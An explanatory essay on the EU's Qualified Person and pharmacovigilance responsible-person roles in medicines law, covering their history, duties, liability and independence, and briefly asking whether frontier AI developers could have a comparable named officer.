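# Qualified persons in European medicines law, and whether AI developers could have them

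## What a qualified person is and what legal responsibility means

European Union medicines law assigns two safety duties to named individuals inside pharmaceutical companies. A Qualified Person (QP) must certify each batch of a medicine before the manufacturer can release it for sale. A qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (QPPV) is responsible for the system through which a company collects reports of harm from the medicines it already sells, assesses them and acts on them. The QP role dates from 1975, and the QPPV role took shape between 1993 and 2012.

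The rules for both roles are mainly in *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001). The EU published a successor, Directive (EU) 2026/2649, and a companion regulation on 3 December 2026. Both enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most of their provisions apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for research on children's medicines. Until then, QPs and QPPVs work under the 2001 directive.

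### A batch in quarantine and a call at night

Suppose a factory has just packed a batch of blood-pressure tablets, a batch being the output of one production run. The warehouse may not ship them to customers until a qualified person (QP) certifies the batch. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the EU guidance on batch release, an uncertified batch should stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site. The company keeps it apart with labels and separate storage, or with a block in its software. The QP must be satisfied that the factory followed good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding standards for making and testing medicines, and that the tablets match what the regulator approved. The QP then signs a certificate in his or her own name, which begins "I hereby certify that".

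A year later the tablets are in thousands of homes, and hospital doctors in two countries report liver failure in patients who take them. A regulator who wants the company's data on a Saturday night needs one person to call, the QPPV. The EU guidance on the role, published in English by the Romanian medicines agency (ANM, 2013), includes acting as the authorities' single contact point 24 hours a day. The company must also arrange a back-up for absences. The QPPV must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a department or a shared mailbox. No tablets are left to hold in quarantine by this stage, so the QPPV can influence what happens only through the company's monitoring system and its dealings with regulators.

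### The companies and authorities around them

The manufacturing authorisation holder is the company licensed to make or import a medicine. Directive 2001/83/EC requires an applicant for this licence to have the services of at least one QP, and the authority issues the licence only after its own agents have checked the application. The company must then give the QP the facilities to do the job, and must tell the authority immediately if it replaces the QP unexpectedly. An owner with the right qualifications may act as QP, so in a very small firm the licence holder and the QP can be the same person.

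The marketing authorisation holder is the company licensed to sell the medicine. It may own the factory or buy the tablets from a manufacturer under contract. No medicine can go on the market in a member state without a marketing authorisation. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the holder stays legally responsible even if it appoints a local representative. Under Article 104 of the directive, the holder must have a QPPV "permanently and continuously" at its disposal and must send that person's name and contact details to the regulators. When the QPPV changes, the company should notify the European Medicines Agency (EMA) within 10 calendar days, according to EMA's *New Organisation First User EU QPPV/RP or Change of EU QPPV/RP* (2018).

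Each country has a competent authority, the national medicines regulator, which licenses and inspects companies and may enter a manufacturer's premises at any time. EMA, an EU agency, has a core role in coordinating the network (the national authorities, the European Commission and EMA itself) that authorises and supervises medicines, according to EMA's *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2025). A QP deals mostly with the national authority that licensed the factory. A QPPV answers to national authorities and to EMA, because one medicine may be on sale in many member states.

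The company still has final responsibility. The European Commission places "ultimate responsibility" for a medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime on the marketing authorisation holder, while making the QP responsible for each individual batch. The rule for drug safety is similar, since under the guidance that ANM adopted, a company may hire an outside contractor as its QPPV but keeps ultimate responsibility for every pharmacovigilance task. The word "responsible" therefore has at least two meanings in these texts, and readers cannot tell from it who pays or who loses their career when something goes wrong.

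### Four kinds of personal liability

A legal duty is something the law requires a person or company to do. Liability is exposure to a sanction or claim if somebody fails to do it. Personal liability means that an individual, not only the company, can face that sanction or claim. The four kinds of personal liability differ in who brings the case and what the individual could lose.

**Criminal liability** means a QP can be prosecuted in court, and a conviction may lead to a fine, a criminal record or prison. The prosecution usually has to prove some degree of fault to a high standard, so it is much easier to prosecute a QP who knowingly signs for a batch that failed its tests than one who honestly misjudges a complicated file.

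**Civil liability** is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. An injured patient who sues has to show that the defendant is responsible for the harm, and in medicines the natural defendant is a company. Under Article 47a of Directive 2001/83/EC, manufacturing authorisation holders count as producers and are liable for damages under the EU's 1985 rules on defective products, which do not require the patient to prove negligence. A patient who can use those rules has little reason to sue a salaried employee, who has less money and whose personal fault the patient would usually have to prove.

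**Administrative liability** is enforced by the regulator, without a criminal trial. The regulator may suspend a person, remove them from its register or, in some legal systems, fine them. The 2001 text contains one such measure for QPs. Article 52 allows member states to provide for a QP's temporary suspension as soon as administrative or disciplinary proceedings begin, so a QP can lose the right to work before anyone has established a breach.

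**Professional liability** is discipline by a professional body, such as a chamber of pharmacists, which can reprimand members or end their right to practise. It applies only to QPs whose profession has such a body. Many QPs are pharmacists, but the directive also admits graduates in other subjects, including chemistry and biology, and a biologist may have no professional licence.

One false signature could in principle lead to all four. An employer may also dismiss the person, which can hurt more than a modest fine, but dismissal is a matter between employer and employee. An employer can also dismiss someone for doing the job properly, which is one reason to keep dismissal separate from legal liability.

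### When the duty is personal and the penalty is not

Article 104 of Directive 2001/83/EC makes the QPPV responsible for establishing and maintaining the company's pharmacovigilance system. Article 102 requires member states to back the pharmacovigilance rules with "effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties", but the penalties it describes are for a marketing authorisation holder that fails in its obligations. Neither article sets a penalty for the QPPV, though a member state can add one in its own law. Where it has not, the penalty for a QPPV's neglect of this duty falls on the employer.

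Article 52 of Directive 2001/83/EC requires member states to ensure that individual QPs fulfil their duties, either through "appropriate administrative measures" or by making them subject to a professional code of conduct. Articles 101 to 105 contain no equivalent provision for the QPPV. But suspension is optional, and Article 52 itself requires neither a criminal offence nor a right for patients to sue the QP. A country could satisfy it with a code of conduct and a disciplinary committee.

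Protection from liability is just as uneven. An authority may recommend or require an unauthorised medicine, or an unauthorised use of an approved one, in response to an epidemic or a chemical or nuclear release. Article 5 of Directive 2001/83/EC then requires member states to shield marketing authorisation holders, manufacturers and health professionals from civil and administrative liability for the consequences. It does not name QPs or QPPVs. A QP who is a practising pharmacist might qualify as a health professional, and a national statute might extend the protection to a manufacturer's staff, but the directive does not make clear whether QPs and QPPVs are protected.

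A duty may be useful even without a personal penalty. The regulator knows whom to question, and the individual has a legal ground for demanding staff or data from reluctant managers. Judging whether that is enough to change what companies do requires evidence beyond the wording of the directive.

### Directives, regulations and guidance

An EU directive requires member states to achieve a result, and each state writes the necessary rules into its own law in a step called transposition. This is why so many of the articles on QPs begin with "Member States shall". A QP in Poland, for example, answers under Polish law. A directive on its own cannot make a QP guilty of a crime, since only a national statute can create the offence.

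An EU regulation applies directly to companies and people in every member state, without national legislation to implement it. The QPPV role has appeared in both a directive and a regulation. *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) covers medicines with a single authorisation valid across the EU, and the 2008 version of its Article 23 required holders of those authorisations to have a QPPV living in the Community. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the current reform kept a directive paired with a regulation. According to the recitals reproduced in EU Monitor's *Overwegingen bij COM(2023)192* (2023), this was to avoid fragmentation of national legislation.

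Guidance is the most detailed layer and legally the weakest. It explains how authorities expect companies to meet their obligations. EMA uses "shall" for requirements that come from legislation and "should" for advice on how to carry them out. The guidance that ANM adopted contains both. It says that the QPPV *shall* live and work in the EU and, under a 2012 implementing regulation, that the company *shall* give the QPPV enough authority to influence its safety work. It uses *should* for the 24-hour contact duty. Similarly, the directive requires the QP to sign an entry in a register, while the quarantine arrangements come from guidance. Guidance still has practical force, because manufacturers must comply with GMP principles and guidelines as a condition of their licence, and an inspector who finds pallets moving before certification has a serious finding to report.

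### Why "personally liable" depends on the country

Member states transpose the directive differently, even on simple matters. The directive allows national authorities to request a local contact person who reports to the QPPV. According to an EMA survey of national rules, the Czech Republic required one from every marketing authorisation holder, whether or not its products were on sale there. Denmark had the power to request one under its Medicines Act but had never used it.

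Countries also differ in who serves as a QP. *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*, by Bernd Renger and Oliver Schmidt (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2010), compares two of them. In the United Kingdom, then a member state, scientific societies such as the Royal Society of Chemistry trained candidates, assessed their eligibility and kept a register of them. France required its version of the QP, the *pharmacien responsable*, to be a pharmacist with a seat on the company's board. This person delegated the actual work to the quality department. A sanction for the same mistake would therefore have fallen on a working scientist in the United Kingdom and a company director in France.

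Renger and Schmidt describe the QP's "personal responsibility and liability" as the major difference between European and American manufacturing rules, and they argue that it lets authorities turn quickly to an individual when a batch causes trouble. Renger chaired the advisory board of the European QP Association and knew the work well, so this is the profession's own account of itself. The article is convincing on the QP's duty and registration with the authority, but on liability it cites no penalty, no statute that creates one and no case of a QP who suffered one. People in the industry typically leave out these details too when they call QPs "personally liable". The phrase may mean a possible prison sentence in one member state and a hearing before a professional committee in another, depending on national law.

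The 2026 directive will go through the same process, with each member state writing its own version before most of the new rules apply.

The question for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, is whether a comparable role could work there. A regulator would recognise the officer by name, and the officer would have to approve a model before release or oversee reports of harm afterwards. Any proposal would have to specify the officer's duty, the kind of liability it carries, and the national law that sets the penalty.

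## Batch release: the 1975 European rule and how certification works

### From thalidomide to the 1975 directive

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thousands of babies were born with limb deformities after their mothers took the sedative thalidomide during pregnancy. According to the European Commission's *2015 marks the 50th anniversary of pharmaceutical legislation in the EU*, the determination to prevent a repeat provided much of the impetus for the first European law on medicines. That law, the Council of the European Economic Community's *Council Directive of 26 January 1965* (1965), required companies to obtain an authorisation before putting a medicine on the market.

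That directive did not create the QP, and a QP would not have stopped thalidomide. A QP checks that a batch matches what the regulator approved, but the drug itself caused the deformities, so even a perfectly made batch was dangerous. Other people decide earlier whether to approve the medicine at all.

The model for the QP was French. On NSF's *Compliance Podcast*, Peter Gough of NSF, which trains QPs, traces the role to the *pharmacien responsable*, or responsible pharmacist, who answers for the safety and legality of a French company's medicines. The French obligation has roots in a law of 1803. Under *Article R5124-34* of the French public health code, the responsible pharmacist of an ordinary public limited company must be its chief executive or a deputy chief executive. According to *Pharmacien Responsable et Pharmacien Responsable Intérimaire*, a guide from the Ordre national des pharmaciens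 (the French order of pharmacists), this person may also be liable for the general running of the business, especially if it has no other executive.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a second directive on the harmonization of laws and regulations* (1964) dates from February 1964, before the Council had adopted even the first directive. Eleven years later, the Council of the European Communities' *Second Council Directive of 20 May 1975* (1975), usually known as 75/319/EEC, created the QP. It kept the French idea of a named individual but dropped the requirement that this person be an executive. A manufacturer only had to have the services of a QP at its disposal.

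The drafters gave a largely commercial reason for the rule. Member states were checking medicines from their neighbours even when the country of origin had already checked them. In the recitals, the directive's opening statements of purpose, the Council wrote that it wanted to prevent this duplication and help medicines move between countries. A country would only give up its own checks if it could trust factories it did not inspect. So the directive set minimum requirements for factories and required a person with minimum qualifications to supervise production in each one.

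Article 22 required member states to exempt a batch from controls it had already passed in another member state, if the batch came with control reports signed by the QP.

Public health was also part of the argument. In February 1975, the health minister David Owen told the British Parliament that the draft set minimum manufacturing conditions to safeguard quality in the interests of public health (Hansard, 1975). He added that the Medicines Act 1968 already met practically all of the draft's requirements in the United Kingdom.

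In its *Report on the Approximation of the Laws Relating to Proprietary Medicinal Products* (1980), the Commission of the European Communities listed the compulsory QP among the safeguards on manufacture, alongside licensing and inspection. It credited the safeguards as a whole with making it possible to end systematic checks on imports between member states. The 1975 directive had also created a procedure for authorising one medicine in several countries, but companies had filed only eight applications under it in nearly four years. Governments had accepted each other's batches well before they accepted each other's decisions about which medicines to allow. The Commission was judging its own programme, though, and it published no figures on defective batches before and after 1975. Its report is reasonable evidence that the QP helped medicines to cross borders, but it doesn't show whether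 the QP improved how they were made.

### The licence, the degree and the register

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) keeps the 1975 rules almost word for word. By then, other laws had extended the qualified person's role to veterinary medicines, in 1981, and were about to extend it to medicines for clinical trials.

Article 41 requires an applicant for a manufacturing licence to engage a QP, list the medicines it plans to make and the site where it will make them, and show that it has suitable premises and equipment. Under Article 48, the company must then have a QP "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. Under the 1975 directive, an authority had to suspend or revoke the licence when a manufacturer stopped meeting any of its conditions. A factory that lost its only QP and could not find another therefore risked having to close.

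Under Article 46, as already described, the company must give the QP the facilities to do the job and must tell the authority at once if the QP is unexpectedly replaced. It must also tell the authority before changing any of the details in its licence application.

Article 49 requires a QP to have a university degree, normally of at least four years, in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must include twelve subjects, ranging from experimental physics to toxicology and pharmacognosy (the study of active substances from plants and animals). Few degrees outside pharmacy cover all twelve. Renger and Schmidt, in Pharmaceutical Technology, explain that graduates in other disciplines must make up the missing subjects through extra study, and that the national authority decides whether they have done enough.

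A candidate also needs two years of practical experience with one or more licensed manufacturers, analysing medicines and carrying out the tests that ensure their quality. A five-year degree reduces this to one year and a six-year degree to six months. After six months in a laboratory, then, a graduate of a six-year course could be formally eligible to certify a batch that thousands of people will take. The required experience is all in testing, and none of it has to involve deciding what to do about a doubtful batch or telling a production manager that the batch will not ship.

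People who already did this work in 1975 did not have to meet the new standard. Article 50 still protects them. It originally let them continue only in their own country, but a 2004 amendment extended this to the whole Community.

Under Article 51, the QP must ensure that the factory has made and checked each batch in line with national law and the marketing authorisation. A medicine from outside the EU must also go through a full analysis in a member state. A 2011 amendment against falsified medicines also requires the QP to ensure that the packs carry their safety features, which help pharmacists spot fakes and tampering. The QP certifies all this in a register, which must be up to date and open to the authority's inspectors for at least five years, or longer if national law requires.

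### Recognition by each country, with no EU register

The register in Article 51 lists batches, and no EU register lists the QPs who certify them. Article 40 of Directive 2001/83/EC requires member states to enter manufacturing licences in a shared EU database, but neither it nor the articles that follow create an EU list, examination or certificate for QPs. Each country decides whom to recognise. According to Renger and Schmidt, some countries register their QPs and others formally approve them.

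The United Kingdom, which kept the role after it left the EU, combines a licence entry with assessment by professional bodies. According to NSF, British regulators chose this route because they concluded that no single undergraduate degree covered everything a QP needed. The bodies for pharmacy, chemistry and biology assessed people separately until 1992, when they set up a joint scheme with one curriculum and one code of practice. A panel drawn from all three professions now examines candidates orally about realistic decisions. The examination partly fills the gap in the directive's experience requirement.

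Passing alone does not let anyone release medicines. According to the Joint Professional Bodies' *QP Code of Practice* (2025), each manufacturing licence names the company's QPs and the people responsible for production and quality control. QPs who change employer should not certify anything until they know the new company's products and systems and are named on its licence. The regulator can later remove a QP's name from the licence.

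France relies more on notification. Under *Article R5124-35* of the public health code, a company has a month after appointing a new responsible pharmacist to inform the medicines agency through an online portal. It also sends the order of pharmacists (Ordre national des pharmaciens) a copy of the appointment document, which sets out the person's remit. A decree of March 2022 covered the practical experience these pharmacists need. The order followed it with a reference list of suitable experience, which the agency endorsed, according to the order's *La reconnaissance de l'expérience pratique du pharmacien responsable français*.

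A weakness of national recognition is that there is no European list of QPs. A company in Portugal that wants to hire a QP from Poland would have to ask the Polish authority whether that person is in good standing. National recognition also makes a QP's powers depend on politics as well as competence. When the United Kingdom left the EU, British QPs could no longer certify medicines for release onto the EU market, although their expertise had not changed. An EU-based QP must now recertify batches that British QPs have certified.

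### Annex 16: checking, certifying, moving the stock

Article 51 imposes the QP's duty in a few paragraphs, and Annex 16 gives the practical detail. The first version, the European Commission's *Annex to the Guide to Good Manufacturing Practice for Medicinal Products*, took effect in January 2002, more than 25 years after the directive that created the role. It listed eight routine duties, which its drafters had borrowed from the British code of practice, according to NSF Health Sciences' *Draft Annex 16* (2013), a commentary on the later rewrite. The Commission rewrote the annex because supply chains had become global and member states were interpreting parts of it differently. The current version has applied since 15 April 2016.

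Release has three stages. Staff first follow a set procedure to check how the factory made and tested the batch. A QP then gives the "quality release" by certifying that the batch complies with GMP and its marketing authorisation. Finally, the batch goes into saleable stock or is exported.

Only the middle stage needs the QP's own signature. Before the rewrite, some national authorities had insisted that QPs also perform the last stage, and NSF Health Sciences welcomed a draft that let somebody else do it afterwards. The distinction matters in a large company, where the QP may work hundreds of kilometres from the warehouse. The two sites then need a written agreement, and the QP's notice that the batch is certified must be "formal and unambiguous".

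Before certifying a batch, Annex 16 requires the QP to ensure personally that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra requirements of national law, and that the certification is entered in the register. These are formalities that a QP could complete without learning anything about the tablets.

The main requirements are in a further 21 points. The QP is responsible for all of them but may delegate the work to trained staff or outside companies.

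| Subject | Number of points | What the QP has to be sure of |
|---|---|---|
| The factory | 4 | Staff followed GMP and completed the records; processes remain validated; the company inspects itself |
| Materials and suppliers | 7 | Someone has documented the whole supply chain and audited the sites; active and inactive ingredients meet their standards |
| The marketing authorisation | 4 | Sites, processes and test results match what the regulator approved; data from stored samples still support certification |
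| Open questions | 3 | Staff have assessed any changes and investigated odd results far enough; no complaint or recall undermines the batch |
| Agreements and shipping | 3 | Contracts between sites, transport arrangements and safety features are in place |

No one could check all this alone for every batch, so the QP relies on the pharmaceutical quality system, which comprises the company's procedures, records, training and internal checks. The European Commission accepts this in Annex 16, on condition that the QP has "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". For example, the QP needs some reason beyond tidy batch records to believe that people on the night shift report their mistakes.

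Staff can do most of the checking, but a QP can delegate the signature on a certificate only to another QP, according to *What are the Tasks and Functions of the Qualified Person (QP)?*, an article on an industry website for GMP specialists. Another article on the site, *Will the EU Concept of a Qualified Person spread the World?*, describes the QP's central responsibility as withholding certification until the assurance exists. Hundreds of people at the company help move a batch towards the customer, and the QP's distinctive contribution is being able to stop it. The same article reports that in 2021 an international scheme of 54 inspection authorities began consulting on a version of Annex 16 for its own members, with the title "Authorised Person" in place of Qualified Person.

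### Other factories, imports and audits

One medicine often passes through several companies. A plant in India might make the active substance, one in Ireland might press the tablets, and one in Germany might pack them. Annex 16 requires every manufacturing site in the EU to have at least one QP, so this chain would have a QP in Ireland and another in Germany.

The Irish QP signs a confirmation that identifies the product, the batch and the manufacturing stage, and states that the site did its part in line with GMP and the written agreement between the companies. By signing, the Irish QP takes responsibility for that stage. The German QP, who certifies the finished packs, can rely on the confirmation and share responsibility, or take responsibility for everything. If they share it, all parties must formally agree a document that sets out who is responsible for what, including who assesses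 the impact of any deviation. Without it, each QP could assume that the other had looked into a deviation.

Sharing works only if both QPs know what the regulator approved. NSF Health Sciences noted in 2013 that clients did not always give contract manufacturers' QPs the necessary details of the marketing authorisation. Under Annex 16, a QP who has to confirm compliance with an authorisation should now have access to the relevant parts of it.

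A stricter rule applies to finished medicines from outside the EU. The QP must ensure that a laboratory in a member state fully analyses each batch, unless the EU and the exporting country have an agreement to rely on each other's controls. A company may take the samples at the foreign factory, which saves time, but it must show that they represent the batch as it arrives. That involves an audit of the factory, a study comparing samples from before and after shipment, and random checks afterwards. If a result is unexpected or fails, the company should notify the authority that supervises the certifying site.

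For the Indian plant in this example, the German QP depends largely on audits, which a third company may carry out. The QP should ensure that someone has assessed and approved the audit report in writing, and should have access to the supporting documents. Before certifying a batch, the QP should know the result of any audit with a critical impact on quality. Annex 16 does not require the QP to visit the plant, so the reliability of a certificate can depend on another company's audit.

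### One batch with two possible results

The marketing authorisation for the blood-pressure tablets in the earlier example describes a drying step of 45 minutes (the numbers here are invented). It also contains a registered specification, a set of limits that the finished tablets must meet in testing. One limit is that at least 80% of the drug dissolves within half an hour.

In the first version, a faulty timer leaves the material in the dryer for 70 minutes. The tablets pass every test, and 91% of the drug dissolves in time, but the factory has still departed from the process the regulator approved.

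Annex 16 allows the QP to consider certifying this batch, because the deviation was unexpected and the ingredients, packaging and tablets all meet their registered specifications. The company must first investigate thoroughly and correct the cause, here the timer. It must then assess the risk and conclude that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. It should also consider adding the batch to its stability programme, in which a laboratory keeps testing stored samples as they age. If the product were a vaccine or another biological medicine, the assessment would have to take into account that any departure from the process can have unexpected effects.

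Passing the tests is not enough. If longer drying might make the tablets break down faster after 18 months and nobody has data on it, the company cannot honestly call the risk negligible, and the QP should not sign, even though the test results are excellent. If the production manager wants to keep the longer drying time, the deviation would no longer be unexpected in later batches, and the QP may not sign for them as if it were. The company may need the regulator to approve a change to the authorisation.

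If the QP signs, the certificate will state that the company carried out all manufacturing stages "in full compliance" with GMP and the authorisation, even though the drying did not follow the authorisation. According to NSF Health Sciences, the 2013 draft solved this by treating such a batch as compliant once it met the conditions. The final version simply allows the QP to certify it. The investigation file is therefore important to the QP because it records why a literally inaccurate statement was acceptable.

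In the second version the drying goes to plan, but only 74% of the drug dissolves in time. The QP needs a proper investigation here too, which might show that the laboratory made a mistake and the tablets were fine. If the result stands, the rule on deviations does not apply, because it covers only batches that meet their specifications. The QP cannot sign the certificate, and the company cannot move the tablets into saleable stock. The same would be true of a 79% result, because Annex 16 gives the QP no discretion to decide that a small failure is harmless.

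Refusing to certify a batch can also harm patients, because, as Gough points out in the NSF podcast, a shortage of a medicine can hurt them as poor quality can. He recalls an injectable antibiotic that oxidised and turned pink, which put it outside its specification. Regulators let the supply continue until replacement stock was ready, because the colour made no meaningful difference to safety or efficacy. They could weigh the shortage against the defect, and a QP who wanted the same outcome would have to take the case to them.

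The failed dissolution test is easier to explain to an impatient manager, because the QP can settle the argument by pointing to a limit that the regulator approved before the factory made the batch. With the dryer, the QP has to defend a judgement about a negligible risk, and the manager can dispute it. Anyone who wanted to give an AI developer a similar officer would have to ask how many of that officer's decisions would rest on limits approved in advance and how many on judgement.

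Neither certificate would cover the liver failures that doctors reported in the earlier example. If the factory made the tablets exactly as approved, the QP's certificate is still true. The problem is in the medicine itself, and the marketing authorisation holder is responsible for that.

### How independent the QP is

The QP's main protection is that the company needs one. It cannot get a licence without a QP or sell a batch without a QP's signature, and a chief executive who is not a QP cannot sign instead. Annex 16 also gives the QP access to information, including the supply chain records and audit reports. The company must also provide the facilities for the work. A QP who cannot get a document can leave the batch in quarantine until it arrives.

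The QP has much less protection inside the company. Directive 2001/83/EC makes the QP responsible "without prejudice to his relationship with the holder of the manufacturing authorization", which leaves the ordinary employment relationship in place. According to Renger and Schmidt in Pharmaceutical Technology, companies may choose any reporting line, and some QPs report directly to senior management while others report to the head of quality. The head of manufacturing may also be the QP, if suitably qualified, which means that the person under pressure to meet production targets also certifies the output. In that case, the head of quality control must be a separate and independent person.

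A company may also have several QPs. If one declines to certify a batch, Annex 16 has no rule against asking another. The British *QP Code of Practice* says QPs at the same site should discuss significant differences and take unresolved ones to senior management, who may themselves be waiting for the batch. It adds that a worried QP might do well to contact a professional body or the regulator. The code treats certifying a non-compliant batch as professional misconduct, even when unintentional, but this risk deters the second QP only if they also have doubts about the batch.

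The largest gap is in protection from dismissal. The directive's articles on manufacturing provide none, and they set no minimum term of office. The company can remove a QP without the regulator's consent, and the QP has no right under these articles to give anyone his or her side of the story. National employment law or whistleblower law may help, but it would help other employees too. The duty to report an unexpected replacement helps somewhat, because an inspector who learns that a QP left suddenly can visit and ask why. However, the company does not have to volunteer the reason, and it can describe a forced departure as a planned one.

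In the United Kingdom, professional bodies offer QPs some support. Under the code, a QP facing undue pressure can get confidential advice, and each body will put them in touch with an experienced QP. QPs should also have professional indemnity insurance and show the code to senior management so that managers know what the law requires. These measures are sensible, but they don't limit the employer's power to dismiss a QP.

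French law goes further by having the responsible pharmacist take part in the deliberations of the company's governing bodies when these affect his or her duties. If the pharmacist disagrees with those bodies over public health rules, he or she must inform the head of the medicines agency. Under Article R5124-37, a pharmacist whom the company removes or does not reappoint can ask the order of pharmacists for an opinion on whether he or she failed in public health duties. The order hears both sides before it decides. A favourable opinion gives the pharmacist something to show the next employer and makes it harder for the company to blame the dismissal on poor work, but it does not restore the job.

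Even so, rank and a professional order have not settled the question of these pharmacists' responsibility in France. Under an earlier version of the French code, a member of parliament asked the government for fairer sanctions, in a question published by the Assemblée nationale. The member called the system of responsibility incoherent when these pharmacists committed professional faults against their will. In reply, the government restated the rule that the pharmacist is personally responsible for applying the public health rules.

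## Drug safety monitoring: the responsible person added between 1993 and 2012

The qualified person for pharmacovigilance (QPPV) deals with harms that, like thalidomide's, come from the medicine itself and may show up only after many patients have taken it. European law created the role in 1993, although accounts of it often begin in 2004. Germany probably had a similar post before 1993.

### Germany's officer for drug risks

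The German post is the *Stufenplanbeauftragter*, or graduated plan officer, named after a federal plan that sets out, stage by stage, how the authorities respond when a medicine is suspected of being unsafe. The post probably dates from the second amendment of the German Medicines Act, which the federal government proposed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Arzneimittelgesetzes* (1986).

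A company that puts finished medicines on the German market must appoint an officer who lives in an EU member state and has the necessary expertise and reliability, according to *Graduated plan officer*, a page from BfArM, the federal medicines regulator. The rule also covers firms that distribute a medicine alongside the marketing authorisation holder.

The officer must report drug risks to the authorities without delay. According to HLfGP's *Merkblatt Stufenplanbeauftragter* (2024), a leaflet from Hesse's state health authority, these risks include quality defects and falsified medicines, and the officer must report even suspected ones. The company must tell the authority who the officer is, report every change of officer, and organise itself so that the officer can meet these duties.

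The QPPV rules have the same main elements as today's German rules: a named individual, notification to the authority, and a company that has to make the job possible. But Germany has had decades to align its rules with European law, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the EU copied the German post.

### The 1993 directive

The European role first appears in *Council Directive 93/39/EEC*, which the Council adopted on 14 June 1993. Member states had to apply nearly all of it before 1 January 1995. It added a chapter on pharmacovigilance to 75/319/EEC, the directive that had created the QP, so the same directive provided for both roles for the next eight years. The Council reused the QP wording, requiring the company to have the new person "permanently and continuously" at its disposal.

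Article 29c gave this person three duties:

- to set up and maintain a system that brought together, at a single point in the Community, all suspected adverse reactions reported to the company's staff and sales representatives;
- to prepare the company's safety reports for the authorities;
- to ensure that the company answered the authorities' questions about benefits and risks fully and promptly, including questions about sales volumes.

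As with the QP in 1975, the reason was partly commercial. Under the same directive, a country normally had 90 days to recognise a marketing authorisation that another member state had granted, and could object only on public health grounds. A medicine could now reach many countries quickly, but doctors in each country would report problems to their own authority or the local sales office. Unless the company collected these reports in one place, it could miss a pattern too faint to see in any single country. In the recitals, the Council of the European Communities wrote that it wanted to improve the exchange of information between existing national monitoring systems.

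The 1993 directive also set two time limits that still apply. A company had 15 days to pass on a health professional's report of a serious suspected reaction. In an urgent case, a member state could suspend sales of a medicine on its own, as long as it informed the new European medicines agency by the next working day. From the beginning, therefore, the authorities held the power to stop sales.

### What changed in 2004

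When the EU consolidated its medicines law in 2001, the role moved to Article 103 of Directive 2001/83/EC. By then the role had four duties. The fourth was to give the authorities any other information relevant to a medicine's benefits and risks, including information from studies done after authorisation.

Between 2001 and January 2007, the European Parliament and Council amended only one line of Article 103. *Directive 2004/27/EC* (2004) required the QPPV to live in the Community. The 1993 text had required a collection point in the Community but had not specified where the responsible person should live, so a company could in principle have appointed someone at its headquarters in New Jersey.

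The role began about eleven years before 2004. People date it to 2004, probably because the EU adopted both the residence rule and the new regulation on EU-wide authorisations that year.

### The reform that applied in 2012

Guidance described the role in more detail over the following years. The European Commission's *Volume 9A* (2008) had one section on the QPPV's responsibilities and another on the company's obligations to the QPPV. The Commission carried out a major review of the monitoring system, which led to new legislation in 2010. According to EMA, the main aim was to strengthen and rationalise pharmacovigilance and increase patient safety. The new rules applied from July 2012, when the guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) replaced *Volume 9A*.

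Before the reform, Article 103 listed four tasks for the QPPV. The new Article 104 makes the QPPV responsible for "the establishment and maintenance of the pharmacovigilance system", which now includes scientific evaluation, audits and plans for managing each medicine's risks. The duty to answer the authorities promptly, which the directive had explicitly given to the QPPV, moved into the guidance.

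The individual's legal responsibility therefore became broader and less specific. An inspector can easily establish whether a QPPV answered a letter on time, but much less easily that a QPPV failed to maintain a system when hundreds of people work in it and someone else controls its budget.

### The present law

Three sets of rules now apply together. The first, Article 104, requires the marketing authorisation holder to run a pharmacovigilance system, evaluate all the information scientifically, consider ways to reduce risks, and take appropriate measures. These duties belong to the company, while the QPPV, who must live and work in the Union, is responsible for the system itself.

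The second is Regulation 726/2004. Since the reform, its Article 21 has applied the duties in Article 104 to holders of EU-wide authorisations, so a company does not need a different kind of QPPV for these authorisations.

The third is Implementing Regulation 520/2012, which contains the practical requirements. The company must ensure that the QPPV has adequate theoretical and practical knowledge, define their duties in a job description, and show their place in the hierarchy on an organisational chart.

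The residence rule also covers Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which follow EU medicines law. The United Kingdom has kept a matching role since leaving the EU. The *Guidance on qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (QPPV)* from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, allows the QPPV for a British authorisation to be based in the UK or in the EU and its associated countries. EU law does not accept a QPPV based in the UK, so a person in Manchester cannot be the QPPV for a medicine on sale in Spain.

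None of these rules requires a particular degree, a minimum number of years of experience or an examination. Most of the detail is in GVP Module I, which Romania's medicines agency (NAMMD) adopted as *Decision No. 15/22.04.2013* (2013). Under the module, the QPPV should be able to manage a monitoring system and should have expertise, or access to expertise, in medicine, pharmaceutical sciences, epidemiology and biostatistics. A QPPV who is not medically trained must have documented assistance from someone who is. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module I*, a draft from early 2012, required only access to a medically trained person.

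The company assesses whether a candidate is suitable, for example by looking at university qualifications and experience. EU law does not require a regulator to approve the person first, though the regulator may disagree with the company's choice at a later inspection. If the QPPV's contact details change, the company updates them in an EU database and does not have to apply to change the medicine's authorisation, according to *Is an Update of the QPPV's Contact Details a Variation?*, an article on an industry website.

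### The pharmacovigilance system master file

The pharmacovigilance system master file is the company's description of how it monitors the safety of its medicines. Before 2012, a company sent the authorities a detailed description of its monitoring system with each application for a marketing authorisation. A company with 60 products could have to keep 60 descriptions consistent. Now it keeps one file for each monitoring system and sends only a summary with the application. The summary includes proof that the company has a QPPV, the country where that person lives and works, contact details, the location of the file, and a signed statement that the company has the means to do the work.

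The file covers the QPPV, the company's organisation, its sources of safety data, its computer systems, its procedures and its performance. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module II* (2012), the consultation draft of the guidance on the file, says the company must keep it in the EU, either at its main monitoring site or where the QPPV works. If the main site is outside the EU, the file should be where the QPPV works. An authority can ask for a copy at any time, and the company has seven days to send it.

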